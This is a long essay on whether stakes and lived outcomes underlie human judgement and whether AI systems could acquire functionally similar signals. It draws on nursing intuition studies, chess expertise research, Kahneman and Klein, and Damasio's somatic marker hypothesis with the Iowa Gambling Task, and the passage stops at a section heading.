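# Stakes and lived consequence in human judgement, and whether AI systems can acquire signals that do the same work

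## What the question is, and what a similar signal would have to do

Judgement is deciding what to believe or do where no rule settles the matter. Many people hold that good judgement comes from having had something to lose and having lived with the results, and that artificial intelligence (AI) systems lack it because they learn from text and have nothing to lose. Whether that is true depends on the psychology of expertise, the neuroscience of emotion, how machines learn, and an old philosophical argument about what judging is. Stakes are what the decider stands to gain or lose by the decision. A lived outcome is a result that happened to the decider, whereas a described outcome is one the decider only heard or read about.

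A case from an intensive care unit for newborns gives the view its appeal. In *The Power of Intuition*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2004) describes a nurse, Darlene, who walked past a premature girl's incubator near the end of a night shift and thought that the baby "just looked funny". She found specific signs only when she looked more closely. A heel prick from a blood test was still bleeding, the skin was blotchy, the belly was a little rounded, and the baby's temperature had drifted down all night but stayed within the normal range. Darlene woke the duty physician, who ordered antibiotics at once. A day later a blood culture confirmed sepsis, an infection spreading through the body. Klein thinks treatment would probably have come too late if the physician had waited for that result.

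The baby, Melissa, was in the care of a trainee, Linda, who had noticed nearly all of the same signs. Each had an innocent explanation. A clumsy heel prick bleeds for a while, babies sleep a lot, and a slightly low temperature calls for a warmer incubator, so Linda turned up the heat four times. Her training had covered the symptoms of sepsis, but she did not recognize them when these signs appeared together. Darlene told Klein that the signs are very hard to know "until you see them".

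Darlene had spent six years on the ward and knew from experience that a falling temperature can come before a fever. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 22 articles, calls "knowing" the patient fundamental to a nurse's worry, but Darlene hardly knew Melissa, and Linda knew her better. Darlene's unease must have come from her experience with other babies. She had not suffered their illnesses herself, but she had been present and responsible, and had perhaps lain awake afterwards. The story leaves open whether it mattered that she had something at stake, or only that she had seen many cases and learned how each one ended.

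It is also a story that someone chose because the hunch was right. Nursing research contains many like it. The review *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non-Technical Skills* found eleven papers on senior nurses who used intuition to recognise a worsening patient, sometimes while the vital signs were still normal. Another review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, warns that all its evidence was retrospective and may therefore be biased. Nurses who look back on a crisis may well remember the worries that came true.

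Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided that problem by having nurses on four adult wards rate their worry from 0 to 4 as they worked, over 31,159 patient-shifts. The nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 380 (77%). The share was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the rest, so experience was associated with moderately more accurate worry. However, the study measured time in the job, not what nurses stood to lose, and its design could not separate intuition (quick judgement without conscious steps) from deliberate analysis.

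Some of what such nurses know can also be put into words. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 neonatal nurses about a dangerous bowel infection whose early signs are each easy to explain away. She found that many of the skills needed to spot it were missing from the textbooks, and that nurses learned them from one another or from experience. To her surprise, nurses with about two years on such wards used much the same strategies as those with about ten, though this is weak evidence because the junior group had only five nurses. She then wrote the strategies down as a framework for teaching. Klein's research on sepsis also led to a handbook. Neither project shows that a reader of the handbook would have caught Melissa's infection, but together they make it hard to draw a sharp line between what people learn from experience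 and what they can learn from reading.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that stakes help people learn to judge. The essayist Marc Spranger writes in De Gruyter's *Uncopyable?* that we learn judgement by acting in the world and bearing the consequences. Psychologists can test this, for instance by comparing people who lived through outcomes with people who read about the same outcomes. Even if the claim is true of people, a machine might acquire the same skill in some other way.

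A stronger version is that judgement needs a bodily signal of consequence at the moment of choice, such as a tightening stomach or a quickened pulse. The best-known theory of this kind is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's, in which past outcomes attach bodily feelings, or somatic markers, to kinds of situation. This version can also be tested, because some people have damage that weakens such signals, and if it is right they should choose badly in predictable ways. Darlene's case supports it less than it first appears to, because Klein describes something catching her eye and doesn't mention a bodily reaction such as a pounding heart.

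The strongest version of the claim is that only a being that can be harmed can judge at all. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith defends it in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. Smith divides intelligence into reckoning, which is manipulating the representations a system receives as input, and judgement, which requires the system to hold those representations answerable to the world. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it, because he knows that cups do not do this. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, and would look for the mistake in his own perception. For a system to have judgement, Smith writes, "There have to be stakes, real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable." The system must "give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

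A test score alone could not refute this, because Smith grants that learning systems achieve stunning results in medical diagnosis and still classes what they do as reckoning. He also predicts that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will not bring such systems level with human intelligence, and performance is relevant to that prediction. The coffee cup example explains why a thinker should distrust an impossible appearance, but not why the thinker has to be vulnerable to do so.

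Evidence for one version therefore gives little support to the others. If the nursing data show that experience matters, that is a reason to take the version about learning seriously, but it doesn't tell us whether an invulnerable system could judge.

### Judging well, feeling, and answering for it

People often confuse three questions in this debate. The first is whether a system judges well, meaning that its decisions turn out right. The second is whether it feels anything. The third is whether it can be held responsible for what it does, through blame, punishment or loss of trust.

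Even people can be accountable for an outcome and care about it, yet judge badly. Linda had primary responsibility for Melissa that night and would have had to answer for it if the baby had died. Nothing in the story suggests that she cared less than Darlene did, but she missed the infection.

Spranger's essay shows how easily an argument can move from one question to another. He imagines an engineer who shuts down a nuclear reactor under heavy economic pressure, and observes that the consequences will affect the engineer's name, career and life, whereas an AI cannot lose trust, reputation or sleep. This point concerns who bears the consequences of the decision and gives no reason to expect the engineer to choose better than the AI. Spranger himself considers the absence of emotion an advantage for pure processing. Deb Roy, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps closer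 to accountability alone in *Words Without Consequence* (2026), an essay in The Atlantic. In a passage reproduced by MIT News, he argues that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse", and that a language model offers no such agent. His argument would apply equally to a model that never gave a wrong answer.

We can ask what an internal state does without first settling whether anyone feels it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, report that one of these models has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what it writes. They call the result "functional emotions" and add that this does not imply any subjective experience. Likewise, a functionally similar signal is an internal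 state that plays the same role in guiding choice as a human feeling about consequences, whether or not it is felt.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate what text is likely to come next. Developers build it in stages.

The first stage is pretraining, on a very large body of mostly human writing that includes fiction, conversations, news and forums. For each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The training program looks up the token that the writer actually used and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to it:

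penalty = −ln *p*

A token to which the model gave a probability of one in two brings a penalty of about 0.7, and one given a probability of one in a hundred brings about 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this a very large number of times. The penalty depends only on how probable the model made the words, so a passage that ends with the death of a baby brings the same penalty for those words as an equally unexpected item on a shopping list.

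After pretraining, post-training turns a text predictor into something that can hold a conversation or carry out a task. Sofroniew and colleagues describe developers training the model to write the part of a particular character, usually an AI assistant. Developers cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so where they haven't, the model falls back on what it absorbed about human behaviour in pretraining. These unspecified situations are the ones that call for judgement.

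Post-training commonly includes reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or attempts a task, a human rater or an automatic check converts the result into a number called the reward, and the training program changes the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Some methods also train a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Results therefore also correct current models, which the common picture of a system that has only ever read leaves out. However, a reward is a number that somebody designed, and whether it resembles a stake is a further question.

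Once developers release a model, its weights usually stay fixed, but the text in its context window changes from one use to the next. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, defines the window as all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a working memory separate from the training data. The window holds up to a million tokens on several of the company's 2026 models, and accuracy and recall get worse as it fills.

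Suppose a nurse gave such a model Melissa's chart. The falling temperatures would be in the context window, and whatever the model had learned about sepsis would be in the weights. If the model missed the pattern and the nurse typed in the blood culture result the next day, it could influence everything the model wrote afterwards in that conversation. A new conversation would begin without the result, unless software had saved the text and supplied it again, or the developer had trained the model further.

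### Six properties of a signal about consequences

If researchers found a state inside a machine that resembled worry, they could use the six properties below to judge whether it served the same function as Darlene's unease. The properties are drawn from research on people and are not an established definition. A signal can have some of them without the rest.

1. The system learned it from outcomes. Darlene connected a falling temperature with danger because of what she had seen follow from it. A warning that a designer wrote in as a fixed rule would not qualify, however useful it was.

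2. Similar situations set it off. No two babies on the ward had the same complexion or shape, and Darlene had not been nursing this one. A signal that appeared only when an earlier case repeated itself exactly would be of little use to anybody.

3. It arrives in time to affect the choice. The blood culture was informative, but it took twenty-four hours. Byrne and colleagues cite several studies in which nurses' worry came before any measurable change in vital signs.

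4. It changes the choice rather than accompanying it. This is hard to establish by watching. When worry rose to 2 on the scale that Romero-Brufau and colleagues used, nurses called a clinician in 93% of cases, and when it rose to 4, in 98%. Yet the signs that caused the worry might have prompted the call without it. To find out, an experimenter has to alter the signal, leave the situation alone and see whether the decision changes.

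5. It lasts beyond the episode. Tonight's outcome has to make a difference to some later night, with another patient. A signal might rest on years of earlier learning and guide a whole shift well, and still lack this property if nothing from the shift carried over.

6. It concerns what is good or bad for the system itself. Smith makes something close to this a condition of judging at all, and it is the property that Darlene's case fits least comfortably, since the sepsis threatened Melissa. Darlene's own stake was indirect. It was real enough all the same: Klein reports that many nurses new to neonatal intensive care burn out in less than eighteen months, under the strain of caring for infants who may not survive.

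## How experience turns into intuition

Darlene could tell that something was wrong with Melissa before she could say what it was. The usual explanation in psychology is that she recognised a pattern, much as anyone can see that a friend is tired without listing the signs. This explanation grew out of research on chess players, and it treats intuition as a product mostly of experience and hardly at all of stakes.

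### What a chess master sees

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud about their next move. Masters considered no more moves than weaker players, and perhaps fewer, but the ones they considered were good. Masters could also look at an unfamiliar position for five seconds and then set up nearly all of it again on an empty board.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than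 the beginner had done on the real positions.

So the master did not simply have a better memory. He was not recalling particular games either, because in a further set of nine positions he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in the four he recognised within a second and nearly as many, 79%, in the other five.

Chase and Simon proposed that the master saw the board in chunks, familiar groups of pieces stored as single items. They identified the chunks by timing when he placed each piece. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually defended one another or stood side by side, whereas pieces separated by a longer pause were related hardly more often than by chance. The first chunk the master recalled from a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner. Of the 77 chunks identified in his recall, 60 were of three common kinds: pawn chains, the defensive arrangement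 around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

The results did not fit the theory perfectly. If short-term memory holds a fixed number of items, the master should have recalled larger chunks but no more of them, yet he recalled about eight to the beginner's five. The sample was also tiny, with only three players. Later research changed one detail. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes how experts remember even random material from their own field better than non-experts do. The theory can help explain this, since a random board will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and a player who knows more groups will find more of them.

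Herbert Simon concluded that, in general, a cue in the situation leads an expert to recall something stored in memory, which provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. Kahneman and Klein endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and add that it takes the magic out of intuition. They also cite an estimate that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

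Remembering a position is not the same as knowing what to do in it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat the master's memory as a by-product of understanding how games develop. They also describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees did better if they first read an accurate list of the visible signs, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they examined the picture in their own way. Years of practice had apparently taught them where to look, and the list interfered with that.

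### Klein's fireground commanders

A chess player can take time to check an attractive move, but the commander of a fire crew often has no time to check a decision. In the 1980s, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco studied how commanders choose under this pressure. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which was usually good enough, although the researchers had expected them to compare two.

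Klein called the process recognition-primed decision making. Suppose a commander arrives at a house where smoke is coming from low down at the back and the floor inside the front door is hot. These cues match a pattern the commander knows, a basement fire, and the pattern brings to mind an action, sending a crew through the front door and down the stairs. The commander imagines carrying it out and realizes that the floor might give way as the crew crosses it, because the fire is burning underneath. So the commander changes the plan so that the crew first puts water through a basement window. If no change had worked, the commander would have imagined the next most plausible action. Once an option passes this check, the commander gives the order without asking whether a better one exists.

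A commander draws on the results of earlier fires twice, first to link the cues to a pattern and again to run the mental simulation, which requires knowing what fire does to floors. The commander need not have lived through all of those fires. Kahneman and Klein attribute the commanders' repertoire to more than a decade of "both real and virtual experience", and suppose that the commanders imagined many more fires than they fought, over years of thinking and talking about the job.

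Other researchers have found the same process among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations. But the evidence is mostly what experienced people told interviewers about their decisions, and Kahneman and Klein accept that people often cannot explain accurately why they decided as they did. Researchers in this tradition also tend to rely on colleagues' opinions to identify experts. Their studies are therefore better evidence of how such people decide than of how often they are right.

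### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, started from a case where intuition failed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure after each interview how the candidate would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

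Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition can develop only when the environment is regular enough for some cues to reliably predict what will happen, and when the person has an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

An infant with an infection and a building about to collapse probably both give early signs that a nurse or a firefighter could learn to recognise. Public information about a company does little to predict where its share price will go, because the price already reflects that information. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as poker does, provided that better bets win more often over time. A firefighter may not get the chance to learn, even though fire itself is regular. Kahneman and Klein mention crews facing a skyscraper fire in which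 the building's heat shielding was unexpectedly damaged, a situation they had never met before.

Neither condition involves stakes. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experience brought expertise. Stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly, though a stockbroker can lose money and a career. Those who did well included test pilots, who risk their lives, and grain inspectors, who do not. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were expert at some parts of their work but not others. This is a rough comparison between occupations, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that having something to lose is what makes judgement good.

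Feeling sure of an answer is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, as a moment's addition would show, but about half the students at top universities such as MIT get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. A wrong answer from a rule of thumb feels the same as a right answer from long experience. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

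Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein suggest that this is partly because these professionals would suffer directly from overconfidence. If so, stakes may help people recognise the limits of their skill. But these professions also get unusually clear feedback, so it is uncertain how much of their caution comes from the stakes.

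Feedback can also be clear but misleading. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and complete enough to correct mistakes, from wicked ones, where it teaches the wrong lesson. Routine weather forecasting is fairly kind, because a forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature can check it the next day. To illustrate a wicked environment, Hogarth borrowed the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. He may well have cared a great deal about those patients, and each new case would have made him more confident in his hunches.

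### Caring as a condition of expertise

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and applied mathematician, thought the recognition account left out the learner's involvement. They set out their alternative in a 1980 report and in the book *Mind over Machine* (1986), and developed it in later essays. They divide learning a skill into five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise.

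A novice driver follows rules that need no understanding of the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses signs learned from examples, such as the sound of the engine. Soon there are too many rules and signs to attend to, and the competent driver copes by choosing a goal and ignoring whatever isn't relevant to it. No rule determines that choice, so drivers feel responsible for it. If they take a bend too fast and begin to skid they are shaken, and if they get round safely they are relieved. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is going too fast and then works out what to do, while an expert lifts off the accelerator without having to work it out.

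The Dreyfuses hold that learners move from competence to the two higher stages only if they care how things turn out. When a way of seeing a situation leads to success, the learner's elation strengthens it, and when it leads to failure, distress weakens it. On their view, someone who stays detached and looks for better rules will remain competent and advance no further. Feeling in this account changes what a person learns from an outcome, whereas Damasio's somatic markers influence a later choice as the person makes it.

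This claim can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that caring keeps people practising, paying attention and going back over their mistakes. That is consistent with Kahneman and Klein, who list engagement and motivation among the things that affect how fast skill develops. Larrick and Feiler note that improvement levels off unless people keep taking on harder tasks, and people who don't care are unlikely to do so. The stronger reading is that people learn from the emotion itself, and that no amount of attentive but detached practice could replace it. Only the stronger reading would rule out expertise in a system without feelings.

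The best-known evidence comes from nursing. In *From Novice to Expert* (1984), the nursing researcher Patricia Benner applied the five stages to hospital nurses, using observation and interviews about incidents from their work. Beginners relied on rules and checklists, while experienced nurses described seeing at once what mattered. Benner later studied critical care nursing with Christine Tanner and Catherine Chesla. The resulting book includes a chapter by Jane Rubin on nurses who had years of experience but whose supervisors did not consider them expert. These nurses described their patients with notable detachment. Hubert Dreyfus cited Benner's work to support the view that nurses who do not stay emotionally involved stop developing.

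These studies support the description of the stages fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes nurses to move from one to the next. Benner began with the Dreyfus model and sorted the interviews by it, and she relied on reputation and nurses' own stories instead of counting how often their judgements proved correct. Detachment might hold a nurse back, but a nurse who struggles with the work might also become detached in self-defence. Involvement is also hard on nurses, and if it is part of why so many new neonatal nurses burn out, the experts left to interview are those who could bear it. A better test would measure how involved new nurses are, follow them for several years, and compare their accuracy on cases with known outcomes.

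### A chess network with nothing at stake

Machines allow a more direct test of the stronger reading, because an engineer can supply the feedback without the caring. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with chess, the game where the research on recognition began, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

Chess engines normally search. They try out many sequences of moves and replies and compare the positions at the end. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play without doing so. They took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading search engine, score every legal move in each one, spending a twentieth of a second per move. The result was 15.3 billion scored moves. Stockfish counts advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula turns its count *c*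 into an estimated chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 *c*))

Being one pawn ahead (*c* = 100) gives about 59%. The network, which had 270 million weights, learned to predict these percentages. It estimates the percentage for each legal move and plays the move with the highest, without considering the opponent's possible replies.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the available game points. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorising positions cannot explain the result.

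The network had nothing at stake, since it played no games during training and so never won or lost. It did have the two conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe, both in an extreme form. Its environment was perfectly regular, and a strong engine gave it prompt feedback on every option, including the moves that the players had rejected.

In overwhelmingly won positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans and let the game end in a draw. The scores caused this fault, although it looks at first like a lack of caring. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the network had no basis for preferring the shorter one. They dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the rating was not entirely the network's own.

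Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299, possibly because people resign lost games that programs play on, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues call its play against humans grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run well above in-person ratings and nobody has tested a network of this kind at classical time controls. They found only one record of play against a human outside Lichess, a five-game exhibition that *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports as a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100. The winner was a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's current design.

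Search still makes play much stronger. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated 1,658 when it played its network's first choice and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times per move. Even without search, a network may not rely on recognition alone. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this family have learned to represent good moves some way ahead. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), however, learned priors override this look-ahead. On some puzzles, the winning move appears in the middle layers, but the last layer replaces it with a safer one.

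In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a machine with something close to Chase and Simon's random boards. They trained a similar but much weaker network to copy Stockfish's best move, then gave it positions unlike any in its training. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time on ordinary boards but 2% of the time on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, although 90% of its moves there were still legal. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some kinds of position offer more good moves than others, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

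Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, which search every position from scratch, the network dropped from third place to fifth in a field of six. Against opponents on Lichess, its rating was almost exactly the same as in normal chess. The researchers suggest that human players also depend on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled pieces hurt both sides.

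A network can therefore acquire a skill that resembles a master's intuition, including its dependence on the familiar, with nothing at stake. This counts against the stronger reading of the Dreyfus claim as a statement about skill in general, but leaves open whether people could learn the same way. The network learned from billions of moves scored by Stockfish, so every mistake was marked. A human player learns from thousands of games, and usually gets a single result after an hour's play with no indication of which move decided it. Distress at a loss may be what makes the player go back and find the mistake.

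### Where feedback is poor

Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. Chess has such a source, and systems such as AlphaZero can even learn the game by playing themselves, because the rules determine who has won. Hospitals and courts have nothing comparable for a system to learn from.

People often get no feedback on the choices they didn't make. The chess network received a score for each rejected move, but an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Acting on a judgement can also make it harder to tell whether the judgement was right. If a nurse raises the alarm and the doctor gives antibiotics at once, a baby who recovers may have been saved or may never have been in danger. Darlene got her answer from Melissa's blood culture, but many alarms end without such a test. Neither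 caring more nor using a larger network would supply the missing results.

Training on a convenient substitute for a task can make a system worse at the task itself. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their chess network further on puzzles alone. It improved more at tactics than any other version they tested but lost roughly 260 rating points in actual play, so it would score about 18% against an opponent it had previously matched. The feedback on the puzzles was exact, but solving puzzles is only part of playing chess.

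People have no general advantage over machines when feedback is poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts did better in eight. When cues are weak, a formula does better mainly because it applies them the same way every time, even though it has nothing at stake. But someone has to give it the right variables, many similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions have to stay much the same afterwards. Without these, neither a formula nor a chess-style network has anything sound to learn from. Choosing the measure also requires judgement, because someone has to decide how many false alarms on a ward are acceptable for each infection caught early.

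## How bodily feeling enters decisions

Recognition can suggest an action, as it did for Klein's fire commanders, but many decisions involve several options and no familiar pattern. Damasio thinks that feelings left over from past outcomes help people choose in such cases. He came to this view by studying patients who reasoned well in tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives.

### The case of Elliot

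At 35, Elliot lost his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, in an operation for a brain tumour. Linquist and Bartol describe the effects in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*. Before the operation, Elliot was a successful accountant with a family. Afterwards, he was late and disorganised at work and lost his job. He lost his savings in an ill-judged business partnership, and his marriage soon ended. He found several other jobs but could not keep any of them.

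His test results did not explain any of this. He scored normally or better on intelligence, memory and social understanding, and could talk about business and finance better than most people. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, add that his attention and working memory were unimpaired. Damasio was struck by how little Elliot seemed to feel. Later experiments showed that people with damage to this region had unusual bodily responses to emotional material but not to neutral material.

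Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion had caused the bad decisions. The case alone cannot establish this, because the same operation could have caused both problems separately. In 1985 Damasio and his colleague Paul Eslinger considered another explanation. Elliot did well on problems described to him in words, with all the relevant facts together. In life the facts reach a person at different times and through different senses, and he may not have noticed that they added up to a problem. Linda may have missed Melissa's infection for a similar reason.

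### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's best-known account of the theory is his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Linquist and Bartol illustrate the theory with a girl who runs into the road after a ball and whose mother scolds her sternly. The scolding upsets her and her body reacts, and her brain then links this reaction to the sight of a ball rolling into the road. In Damasio's account, the reaction depends on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, and the link depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The next time a ball rolls towards the road, the link partly restores that bodily state. Her brain senses the change, and she stops before weighing up what to do.

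The remembered reaction is the somatic marker. A negative marker works as an alarm and a positive one as an incentive, and the person may be unaware of either. When an adult considers several options, each can set off a marker. Options with negative markers drop out early, while those with positive markers hold the person's attention, and the person then applies ordinary reasoning to the few that remain. Markers therefore assist reasoning rather than replace it. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* says the theory's critics tend to miss this point.

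A person without markers would have to compare the advantages and disadvantages of every option. When too much is unknown to do this, Damasio expects the person either to hesitate endlessly or to choose something most people would reject at once. His group calls this condition "myopia for the future".

Damasio proposes that the brain can skip the bodily reaction by using an "as-if" loop, in which the regions that normally register the body's state behave as if the body had already reacted. Dunn and colleagues compare this to the way the brain predicts the result of a movement before the muscles have finished making it. The loop saves time, and according to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain uses it more often than not. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a person who chooses well without any bodily reaction might be using the loop.

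### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary tests had not detected Elliot's problem, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa designed a card game to resemble real-life decisions. Researchers have since given the game to language models. The player starts with a $2,000 loan in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks. The experimenter tells the player that some decks are worse than others, but not that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card wins money, and some also bring a loss.

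| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from either bad deck, A or B, bring 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250, an average loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from either good deck, C or D, bring 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250, an average gain of $25 a card. Someone who drew only from the bad decks would lose $2,500 by the end, which is more than the loan. But deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, so a player can be $900 ahead on that deck and $250 behind one card later.

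In the first experiment, in 1994, 44 healthy players gradually moved to the good decks. Six patients whose damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring the bad ones. Elliot took the test several times and never learned to avoid the bad decks.

Two years later the Iowa researchers added a measure of skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. It rose in all twelve healthy players and all seven patients after they won or lost. In the healthy players, it also began to rise in the seconds before they drew a card, and rose more when the card was from a bad deck. The patients never developed this early response.

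In an experiment published in 1997, researchers stopped the game every ten cards or so to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks at around card 50 and a clear idea at around card 80. Their skin responses and their preference for the good decks appeared earlier, before they could say which decks were good. About 30% of the healthy players never reached a clear idea but still played normally. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them.

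The researchers concluded that the healthy players had made good choices before they knew why, guided by bodily signals. They later reversed the game, so that the good decks brought large immediate losses but even larger gains later. Patients with the same kind of damage did badly at this too, which makes it unlikely that they simply could not resist a big win or did not mind a loss.

### What the players knew

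The 1997 conclusion holds only if the players knew no more than they said. The researchers asked them, "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game," and also asked how they felt about it. A player who was only suspicious of deck B might well not have mentioned it.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with 40 students. Half of them answered the original questions. The others filled in a detailed questionnaire after card 20 and then every ten cards. They rated each deck, named the one they would pick if they had to stay with it, and estimated what it paid and how often and how much it lost. Maia and McClelland used these estimates to calculate what each player should expect from a card:

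expected result = win per card − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who understood deck B perfectly would answer $100, one loss and $1,250, which gives 100 − 125 = −$25.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The bad decks give good results at first, so a player who draws from them early is following the evidence available. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best results for that player so far.

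Each time players were questioned, from card 20 onwards, most knew that one of their two best decks was the best. Their answers were more reliable than their choices. Only two players chose well and rated the decks correctly without giving figures that justified the choice. One of them had played at random for most of the game, and the other had explained her preference in words. The half of the sample given the longer questionnaire drew much the same cards as the other half, so the questionnaire had probably not taught anyone the strategy.

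This removes the best evidence that bodily signals came before conscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland also point out that, even in the 1997 data, players' tendency to choose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant. They admit that their own results are limited too, because a player who can state the right strategy when asked may still have chosen for some other reason.

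In 2005 Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the theory had never depended on unconscious choice, only on an emotional signal that could be conscious or not. They emphasised that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. If knowledge were enough, these patients should have played well, and if knowledge caused the skin responses, they should have had those too. Dunn and colleagues consider the reply a retreat, because the same group had earlier put great weight on signals that come before knowledge. But the point about the patients is a good one, and Maia and McClelland's study could not answer it because its participants were students with healthy brains.

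Maia and McClelland suggest instead that the damage breaks a connection through which knowledge normally affects both action and sweating. The patients may have particular difficulty giving up a habit that used to be rewarded. The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues answer that stopping a habit itself requires an emotional signal. That may be true, but it allows the theory to explain almost any result in the shuffled game.

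### What skin conductance can show

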